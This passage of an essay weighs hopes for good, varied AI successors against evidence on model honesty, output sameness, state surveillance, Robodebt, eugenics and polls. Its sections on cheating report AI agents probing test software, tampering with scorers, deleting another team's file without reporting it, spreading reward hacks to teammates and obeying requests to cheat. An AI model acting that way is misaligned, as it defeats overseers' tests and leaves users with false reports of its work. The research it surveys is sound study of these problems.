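Shiller assumes that designers could leave human vices out of artificial minds and make those minds more varied than ours. Today's AI models are far from the wise and affectionate successors he imagines, but they are the closest thing to an artificial mind that anyone can experiment on. Researchers have tested how honestly these models behave and how much their answers differ.

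### Good moral advice

In Alan Turing's test, a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. A moral Turing test applies the same idea to judgements of right and wrong. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed a representative sample of 299 American adults moral evaluations by humans and by GPT-4, then a leading language model. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations more highly on almost every measure when they didn't yet know the source. When asked to pick out the machine's answers, they did better than chance, so GPT-4 failed the usual kind of Turing test, possibly because its answers seemed too good.

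In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with a more demanding human standard. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by a professional philosopher.

These ratings measure what readers think of a piece of writing, and style may affect them. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) explains that emotional language, personal opinions and displays of confidence make a model seem more human, particularly when it gives moral advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) finds that people's trust in ethical advice depends partly on whether they are told its source.

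Excellent advice is weak evidence of good conduct, because giving it requires no sacrifice. A corrupt official can explain clearly why bribery is wrong, and Rakić's tired bus passenger knew that he should give up his seat. A language model has learned from many explanations of why cheating is wrong, so it can easily write another. To find out whether it cheats, researchers have to give it a task in which cheating would help.

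### Cheating at work

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every test the institute uses to measure what models can do. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find hidden text in a simulated computer system while following clear rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 cheated about 14 per cent of the time. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked unrelated systems and probed the testing software for the answer.

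CyberScoop reports that fewer than 50 per cent of the models called the rule-breaking wrong when a user challenged them. The models evidently didn't judge their own conduct by the standards they can explain well in an essay.

More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers suspect that training methods cause the cheating. If so, better training might remove it, which partly helps Shiller's case. But designers can't assume that more intelligent models will automatically be honest.

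Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark that measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios come from 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table adds figures for Claude and Grok from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

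| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

"Cheating" here covers tampering with the program that scores an agent's work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A human who did the same might be careless rather than dishonest.

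An average can also hide frequent cheating in a single scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8 per cent. Even that rate is not negligible for software that people can copy. If a million copies each did ten tasks a day and met the same temptations as in the tests, they would cheat 80,000 times a day. Models that suspect a test are harder to judge, because they may behave better in it than in ordinary work.

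### Cheating in company

Most of these tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use teams of agents that build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on whether cheating spreads within such teams. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests or writing code that merely produced the expected answers. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault.

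When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions, labelled as accepted or rejected by the system. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record contained only honest work.

In these teams, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the opening round, when the record was still empty and no one had planted an example of cheating. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the instructions for a team with an empty record, only 4 out of 68 did. The rule against cheating was the same in both cases, but agents were less likely to follow it when they had read the sentence about what the system accepts.

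Catching the cheat didn't fully stop others from copying it. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In another, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat.

Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, as when people drop litter where others have dropped it. It also supplies a method that works on a problem where every honest attempt fails. The first explanation accounts for the effect of the labels, and the second helps explain why agents copied even rejected cheats.

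Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the system had not yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if the system had already accepted it. In a separate experiment with unlabelled work, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the later figure was 12 per cent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

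The habit carried over to new tasks only in some settings. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem went on to cheat on a second, even though its record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen an empty record both times. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. This is quite reassuring, because starting a new conversation is much easier than retraining a model.

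Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a model that never cheats in one setting can cheat in another. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs, and Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

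People may influence one another in a similar way. Mann, Garcia-Rada and colleagues (2014), in *Everybody Else Is Doing It*, asked 1,687 pairs of friends or relatives how likely they would be to tell various lies. Answers within pairs were correlated for three of the four kinds of lie, even when the two people were not biologically related. However, honest people may choose honest friends, and participants only predicted what they would do. Vaid's evidence that exposure causes cheating is stronger because the experiments gave otherwise identical agents different records to read.

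These results are a serious problem for anyone who plans to certify an AI before giving it power. A government that tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have seen a 7 per cent cheating rate and might have been shocked by how the model behaved in teams.

### Machines as accomplices

Even if a machine had no vices of its own, people could still use it to act on theirs. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments in which people could get a machine to cheat for them. In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a two as a six earned them an extra four cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others gave instructions to a simple program. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate.

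| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine, because they dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to write an explicit instruction to lie, such as "report a six when I roll a two".

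However, the dial may exaggerate the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a person who chose at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time, whereas somebody who reported their own rolls counted as dishonest only if they made a false report. The main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reports instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, so the difference isn't just a result of the sorting. But the fall from 95 to 15 per cent shouldn't be taken as a measure of how many people the machine made dishonest.

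In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and 975 other people and several language models carried them out. A fourth study used a tax game, in which people earned money and then declared their income, with 35 per cent of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. In these two studies, humans obeyed about 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The models obeyed about 60 per cent of such requests in the tax game and 95 per cent in the die-roll task.

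Of these experiments, this one compares human and machine conduct most directly, because both received the same kinds of instruction. It is out of date, because the models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the end of the user's instructions helped more than reminding the models about fairness and integrity. Such bans are impractical as a general safeguard, because someone would have to foresee each kind of cheating.

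A human workforce offers some protection against bad orders, because some people refuse them. Suppose a scheme needs ten people to cheat and each independently has a 40 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is about 1 in 10,000. With ten machines that each obey 95 per cent of the time, it is 60 per cent, and copies of one model might not decide independently. In practice organisers would look for willing people, so the real chance with humans would be higher than 1 in 10,000, but a dictator would still find it easier to recruit the machines.

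Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that people who delegated were more cooperative in a game where group members must contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. Committing to a plan in advance may help when people are tempted to leave the contributing to others. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) examined how people treat others who let a language model decide for them. People were about as generous toward someone who had chosen to delegate (0.53 on the same index) as toward someone for whom the model had taken over at random (0.55).

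Köbis and colleagues also found that 74 per cent of participants in the third and fourth studies would rather do the task themselves in future. Leaving people that option might prevent some dishonesty. But when participants in a further experiment could choose an agent by its record, they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. Companies competing for such customers would have a reason to leave some vices in their agents.

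### How often do people cheat?

In 2019 Philipp Gerlach and colleagues pooled 565 experiments on human dishonesty, the largest collection of evidence on the subject at the time. They found that how much people cheated depended heavily on the task, the reward and who took part. *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* reports that, in their results, people lied less in experiments that deceived them, but only in games where one player sends information to another, not when people reported coin flips or die rolls.

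*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* shows how much the rate of lying can depend on the task. In the experiment, 33 per cent of the future managers lied when the lie would benefit only themselves, and 79 per cent lied when it would also benefit the other player.

There is therefore no single human rate of cheating to set beside Gray Swan's figures.

| Who | Situation | Share that cheated |
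|---|---|---|
| People | Reporting their own die rolls on a screen | about 5% |
| Future managers | A lie that benefits only themselves | 33% |
| Future managers | A lie that benefits both players | 79% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | Programming alone with a faulty test | 7% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | The same, after seeing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Gray Swan's scenarios | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gray Swan's scenarios | 62.8% |

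The human and model figures measure different things, so they don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is more honest than the average person or that Gemini 3.8 Flash is less honest than a future manager. The people cheated for money, while the models cheated to complete a task. The human figures give the share of people who lied, while Gray Swan's give the share of a single model's runs that involved cheating. Gray Swan also chose scenarios that would reveal cheating, so other scenarios would give different rates.

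Even two die-roll experiments can be hard to compare. People often roll in private, so researchers must use the group's average report to estimate how many lied. A fair die averages 3.5. If a share *q* of people always report a six and everyone else is honest, the average report will be 3.5 + 2.5*q*, so an average of 4.25 suggests that 30 per cent always report a six. But the same average could come from a larger number of people who each exaggerate slightly. Köbis and colleagues could see every roll because it appeared on a screen, and people tend to be more honest when researchers can see their rolls.

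A fair comparison would give human programmers Vaid's faulty tests, the same rule and the same record of accepted cheats. Some would surely copy the cheat, especially if their pay depended on passing. Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence supports a limited version of Shiller's assumption. Designers can make some kinds of cheating rare, as they have in the best models, but a vice they remove in one situation can reappear in another.

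### Better stories that resemble one another

Experiments on variety raise a different difficulty, because something can help each person and still make the group less varied. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Independent readers judged the stories with AI help more creative, and rated them about 8 per cent higher for novelty than unaided stories when the writers could see up to five ideas. But the stories with AI help were also more alike than the unaided ones.

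Each writer therefore had a good reason to use the model, although the collection became less varied. Suppose a hundred poets each want an image for time, and a model suggests a river to eighty of them. Each of the eighty may write a better poem than they would have alone, but a reader of the whole anthology will soon tire of the repeated image. The experiment used one model and a short task, so it doesn't show whether years of using AI would make people think alike.

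If different models gave different suggestions, writers could avoid the problem by using several. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether they do, using more than 70 models and 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". Each model answered every request 50 times. The researchers scored how similar two answers were with software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A score near 1 means two texts are almost the same, and random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

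In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same developer wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

For each request, Jiang and colleagues also pooled answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar to one another. These came from about eight models on average, though all 50 should have come from a single model if each model had a distinct style.

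### How strong is the evidence?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Two metaphors for time will share a subject, a length and much of their vocabulary, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. The researchers therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. The pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8.

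Random pairs are thus a very weak standard of comparison. Jiang and colleagues describe them only as a reference for the scale, but a reader could easily mistake the gap between 0.15 and 0.8 for the size of the problem. Some of the effect remains against the stricter standard, since the original answers exceeded 0.8 roughly two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did.

In the original study, the metaphors for time appeared to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 more recent models and found that 80.5 per cent mentioned a river, 18.4 per cent a sculptor, 16.4 per cent a pickpocket and 13.6 per cent a weaver. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the figures add up to more than 100 per cent.

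They measured this variety with an "effective number" of ideas, which reflects how common each idea is. If two ideas are equally common, the effective number is 2. If one accounts for 85 per cent of answers and the other for 15 per cent, it falls to about 1.5. The effective number was 6.2 for all 750 answers, but 1.9 for those that committed to a single metaphor. The researchers are right that the two-group description was wrong, but answers dominated by one metaphor are hardly more varied than answers split between two.

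The sameness has also persisted in newer models. Across twelve subjects, a recent model's answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the 2025 result. Answers about time were among the least varied, so looking at that subject alone makes the problem seem worse than it usually is.

Neither study compares the models with people, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Humans have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and a hundred people asked for a metaphor for time might mostly choose a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them, so they didn't use the answers. Their failure is a small sign that machine writing is replacing human variety, at least among people paid to answer questions online.

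### Can the sameness be reversed?

Jiang and colleagues tried an existing method of choosing words designed to increase variety. It reduced extreme repetition, but 81 per cent of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.7. The researchers therefore want developers to train models differently, so that users get varied answers without adjusting anything.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried a simpler approach: changing the request. They told models to be creative, to avoid clichés, or to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. The strongest instruction asked the model to be a poet known for startling imagery. By one measure of how many different directions the answers took, variety more than tripled. Developers could add such instructions automatically, so users wouldn't have to know about them.

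It is less clear that the models produced more ideas. Under the strongest instructions, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers that could be classified. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and many more answers could not be classified. The researchers also didn't check whether the startling metaphors were any good. So an instruction can push a model away from its most common answer, but nobody has shown that it makes the model's answers as varied as people's.

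These results count against assuming that having many developers will produce variety, since rival companies in several countries have produced models that often give similar answers. They don't refute Shiller's claim that artificial populations could be more varied than ours. He was thinking of minds that designers had deliberately made different, whereas these models learned from similar text and their developers compete for similar customers.

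Alignment training, which developers use to correct bad behaviour and teach a model to behave as they want, may partly explain the loss of variety. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies that link the two. They collected 31,250 human judgements of AI answers, with 25 people judging each item. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and when they did, the automatic scorers that developers use in training matched human ratings less well. A scorer that always rates one answer above the rest could teach a model to give only that answer where people would have been happy with several.

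If so, training that removes the vices could also remove some of the variety, and Shiller's successors would be good but rather alike. This conflict is not inevitable, because an honest model can still write many different metaphors for time. Developers could be strict about cheating and still reward unusual answers, though they would have to value variety enough to devote resources to it.

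## The record of states that watched, scored or bred their people

Governments have tried for more than a century to rid their populations of vices, or at least to make those vices harmless. They have filmed people in the street, automated decisions about who owed them money, and sterilised people whose children they did not want. These programmes are the closest we have to a real trial of the surveillance, automated rule and deliberate improvement that Bostrom, Alexander and Savulescu discuss mostly in theory.

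The results are hard to interpret because governments put cameras where crime is high and buy facial recognition where people protest. To find out what a policy did, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

### Cameras and crime

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) reviews 40 years of research on closed-circuit television. It pools studies that compare places with and without cameras. Suppose thefts fall from 100 to 80 in a car park with new cameras, and from 100 to 92 in a similar one without them. We would expect the first car park to have had 92 thefts without cameras, so the cameras prevented about 13 per cent of those thefts, not 20 per cent.

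Thirteen per cent is also the average reduction in the review, but the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* shows how much it varies.

| Place or type of crime | Studies | Effect of cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 76 | 13% less crime |
| Car parks | 8 | 37% less |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% less |
| Town and city centres | 33 | no significant effect |
| Drug crime | 6 | 20% less |
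| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% less |
| Violent crime | 29 | no significant effect |

Cameras reduced crime only when somebody watched the pictures live. Schemes that combined cameras with other measures, such as better lighting and fences, cut crime by 34 per cent, though it is unclear how much of this was due to the cameras. Only 6 of 50 studies found signs that crime had moved nearby. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* adds that the review found no significant effect in the United States.

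If a council installs cameras after an unusually bad year, even a careful comparison can mislead, because crime would probably have fallen the next year anyway. Randomised trials avoid this problem. *Surveillance cameras and crime*, a review of randomised and natural experiments, also concludes that cameras can reduce crime in several settings and may reduce theft from supermarkets.

*Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined China's camera networks between 2014 and 2019. Cities that already had local camera manufacturers tended to install more cameras, whatever their crime rate. Ma and colleagues used this difference to find that crime fell more steeply in cities with denser networks, especially crime in public view, at a cost of about $6,373 per crime prevented. The method works only if camera factories have no other connection with falling crime, which is doubtful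 if they also bring jobs. The study also links the cameras to greater satisfaction with the government, but people under close surveillance may be careful about what they say in a survey.

The cameras had no effect on violence, which is discouraging for anyone who wants surveillance to protect civilisation from mass murderers. But these were ordinary cameras in public places, so the finding may not apply to Bostrom's freedom tags, which would record every conversation.

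### Cameras that recognise faces

Live facial recognition compares every passing face with a list of people the police want to find. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, that ended in March 2026. Officers made 173 arrests, and the system produced one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by. Crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same months a year earlier.

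The police caught some dangerous people, but they give no figures for a comparable area without the cameras. One arrest every 35 minutes means that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours, or 2 per cent of the six months. The cameras could hardly account for the whole fall in crime unless the people arrested had been committing a large share of the crime.

Results from other police forces are weaker. According to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026), police in Essex scanned 2.2 million faces in two years and made 117 arrests, or nearly 19,000 faces for each arrest, compared with about 2,700 in Croydon. Essex police paused their use of the cameras after a study found racial bias, but a separate government test of the same technology found no statistically significant racial difference, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses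 facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Computer Weekly reports that researchers who evaluated 69 trials in South Wales could not quantify any effect on crime prevention.

The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'* suggests why the evidence is so thin. Karen Yeung and a colleague argue that London's early "trials" were police operations, in which officers arrested people, rather than experiments. The low rate of false alerts in Croydon is impressive, but it is little guide to how a system like Bostrom's would perform, because matching a face to a photograph is much easier than recognising a plot by someone nobody suspects.

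### Protest in China

The same technology can also help a government stay in power. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats in China with records of government purchases. The police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after local unrest rose.

It is harder to tell whether these purchases prevented later protests, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a city's weather, such as thunder and rain, affects whether people protest there too. The researchers could therefore estimate how much unrest to expect from the weather, and check whether there was less where the police had more AI.

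An increase of one standard deviation in a city's stock of police AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by about half, but cameras alone didn't reduce it. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools made no significant difference, so the explanation is probably not that well-run cities buy more technology and also have fewer protests.

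The study's main estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance in two of its four versions. Only the weather part of the design resembles an experiment, and cities with more police AI may control people in other ways that the data don't cover.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, uses newer data and also finds, like Beraja and colleagues, that cameras alone achieve little. It locates cameras in 8.2 million street-level photographs and compares their positions with the sites of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, above all where cameras were also dense, though this is only an association. The paper's explanation is that facial recognition lets the police identify organisers and stop them before a crowd gathers. Cameras without facial recognition discouraged protest only within about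 200 metres, and some protests may have moved a few streets away.

Here a government used facial recognition to find organisers in advance, much as Bostrom wants to find terrorists, but its targets were people with grievances. Beraja and colleagues also found that companies with these police contracts produced nearly 50 per cent more software within two years and became more likely to export. Repression in one country may therefore help fund the tools used for it in others.

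### Reading while the government watches

Sotala predicted that people under surveillance would censor themselves. Researchers could test this after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the American National Security Agency was monitoring internet traffic on a vast scale. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted the monthly visits that 48 English Wikipedia articles received from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles were all legal to read, but they covered subjects related to terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks.

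Average monthly visits fell from about 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million afterwards. Penney also fitted separate trends to the months before and after June 2013, to distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline. Visits had been rising until then, but they fell at once by nearly 25 per cent and continued to decline.

Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15 per cent of its traffic in the same month, so fear of surveillance can explain at most about 10 percentage points of the drop. Traffic to articles about infrastructure, such as bridges and ports, hardly changed, which supports Penney's explanation. But the lasting decline appears only if the analysis leaves out the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, making the later fall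 look larger. The evidence is fairly good for an immediate effect but weak for a permanent one.

### Debts that people didn't owe

In two scandals, a government automated decisions about its citizens and demanded money from people who didn't owe it. This was the main harm in both cases, and official records are enough to establish it without a comparison group.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to save money by recovering overpaid welfare benefits. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The tax office knew only the annual total. Robodebt divided this by the 26 fortnights in the year, which made it look as if the student had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits without reporting it. The student then had to find old payslips to prove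 otherwise, or repay a debt they did not owe.

At its height, Robodebt's automated system sent out about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases officials had previously checked in a year. Many victims complained publicly from late 2016, and members of a review tribunal ruled against the method, but the government conceded only in 2019, when Deanna Amato took it to court. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and reported that officials had received legal advice against the method in 2014, before the scheme began.

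From 2013 the Dutch tax authority looked for childcare benefit fraud with a self-learning program that gave applications a risk score. Staff checked those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Once officials found a fault, they often applied an all-or-nothing rule. Parents who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove that they had paid the last €500 of their own contribution might have to return all of it.

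The program was used to select people for investigation, but the rule caused most of the financial damage. The country's highest administrative court upheld that rule until 2019. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, pursued the case for years, and journalists and two members of parliament helped uncover what had happened. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month.

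These cases are poor evidence against letting an advanced AI govern. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and any good language model today could explain why it was wrong. But ignorance was only part of the problem, because Dutch officials received an internal legal warning in 2017 and carried on. The institutions counted the money they recovered and the fraud they suspected, but not the people they wrongly accused. A more capable system with the same target might only demand money more efficiently.

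### Sterilisation in the United States

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of human stock. Indiana passed the first American compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and some thirty other states followed. These states sterilised more than 60,000 people during the twentieth century, about 20,000 of them in California.

The laws targeted people whom officials called feeble-minded, insane, epileptic or criminal. A widely copied model law by the eugenicist Harry Laughlin also covered blind and deaf people, alcoholics, orphans and paupers. Prejudice and poverty influenced whom doctors chose to sterilise. Using Californian records from 1920 to 1945, Nicole Novak and colleagues found in 2018 that Latina women in state institutions were 59 per cent more likely to be sterilised than other women there.

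The Supreme Court approved such laws in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), by eight votes to one. Virginia wanted to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution who had become pregnant after a rape. The state claimed that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all feeble-minded, though the daughter later made the honour roll at school. Buck's lawyer had close ties to the institution and barely defended her. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination and wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." In 1942 the court struck down an Oklahoma law that allowed the sterilisation of habitual criminals, but it has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*.

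The programmes could not have achieved their aim even if the eugenicists had been right about heredity. Suppose one person in a hundred has a condition that appears only in people with two copies of a gene variant. People who have just one copy, and show no sign of the condition, then carry nine-tenths of the copies. If *q* is the variant's share of all copies of the gene, and the state prevents every affected person from having children, its share after *n* generations is *q*/(1 + *nq*). In this example *q* starts at 0.1, so it would take 22 generations to make the condition ten times rarer and 90, or more than 2,000 years, to make it a hundred times rarer. The geneticist Reginald Punnett published calculations like these in 1917, but states went on sterilising people for decades.

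### Is enhancement the same thing?

Critics often compare modern enhancement to eugenics, and Torres extends the comparison to machines with the phrase "digital eugenics". Defenders of individual choice reply that the great wrong of eugenics was coercion. In 2004 Agar, who later opposed radical enhancement, defended a "liberal eugenics" in which parents would choose for themselves and the state would not impose one ideal of a good human being. Parents who select an embryo to spare their child a painful disease aren't trying to purify a population, and nobody operates on them against their will.

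This reply refutes the claim that the two practices are morally the same. Carrie Buck would have been much better off in a society that let her decide whether to have children. The reply also helps Shiller, who would let anyone go on having human children. But it doesn't protect compulsory moral enhancement, which Persson and Savulescu defended in 2008. Holmes's comparison with vaccination is uncomfortably like the argument that the state may improve people's motives because it already sends children to school, and both leave officials to decide whose traits endanger everyone else.

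Choice can also be less free than it looks. American institutions sometimes made sterilisation a condition of release and recorded the patient's agreement as consent. Employers or insurers could put milder pressure on parents who declined enhancement. Even free choices can lead to results similar to those of coercion. Since Denmark began offering all pregnant women screening for Down syndrome in 2004, the great majority of those who receive a diagnosis have ended the pregnancy. A defender of choice can accept this because no woman had to end her pregnancy, but someone who values human variety for its own sake would still count it as a loss.

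Better technology removes one old objection to eugenics, that it would not work. Embryo selection and gene editing can act on genetic variants that sterilisation could never affect, so a modern programme might achieve what earlier ones failed to. It therefore matters more who controls such a programme.

### Rulers and subjects who are not human

All these rulers were human and needed other humans to carry out their orders. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes the work of Han Zhang, who points out that cameras don't stop a protest unless local police and other workers act on the information. Governments have struggled to check whether those workers were patrolling. Some were presumably lazy or sympathetic, which helped the people under surveillance. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired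 fewer officers after buying facial recognition. An AI that ruled through machines might need no human officers, so its surveillance could be far more effective than any in these studies.

An AI might also be more honest than the officials behind Robodebt, because it need not have ministers to please or a career to protect. But both benefit schemes ended because victims could go to court, journalists could publish and governments eventually obeyed. We have no example of an AI with supreme power admitting it was wrong, or of anyone making it do so.

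We know even less about subjects who are not human. Fear of being watched may have kept Wikipedia's readers away from certain articles. A digital mind might feel no such fear, or might have more reason for it, since whoever ran the computer could rewrite its thoughts. Sterilisation took away Carrie Buck's chance to have more children. A mind designed with no wish to reproduce would not suffer that loss, but somebody would still have decided which minds deserved to exist.

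## Surveys of what people want

Handover and replacement are still only proposals, so researchers can ask people about them before anything irreversible happens. So far they have mostly surveyed Americans.

### A poll about the hopeful futures

In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked a representative sample of slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports the main results:

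| Opinion | Share who held it |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View a future run by AI negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all | 45% |

Only 20 per cent of respondents welcomed a world without work, and 15 per cent were unsure. Teslo concludes that Americans reject even the future that AI developers hope for.

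Most of these majorities are too large to be sampling error, since a poll of this size usually has a margin of error of two or three percentage points. But the figures in the third and fifth rows differ by eight points, even though the rows describe much the same world. Some people may think a world run by AI would be bad but still be willing to live in it. The word "superintelligent" may also make the AI sound more competent.

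The result on work agrees with an earlier Blue Rose poll of 12,000 Americans. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that most people thought jobs provide dignity and purpose. Younger people and non-voters were more likely than others to see a world without jobs as freedom to pursue their own interests, but even in those groups fewer than 30 per cent did. The most popular answer about ownership was that every citizen should own an equal share of the robots and AI systems. Many Americans might therefore like the huge dividends in Plan A but dislike the unemployment that comes with them.

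ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, attacked an earlier Blue Rose report on AI in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) because the report's last slide revealed an interest in which messages increase support for Democrats. That report used a different survey, and a partisan pollster can still count answers correctly. But a firm that looks for persuasive messages may be tempted to write questions that provoke strong reactions.

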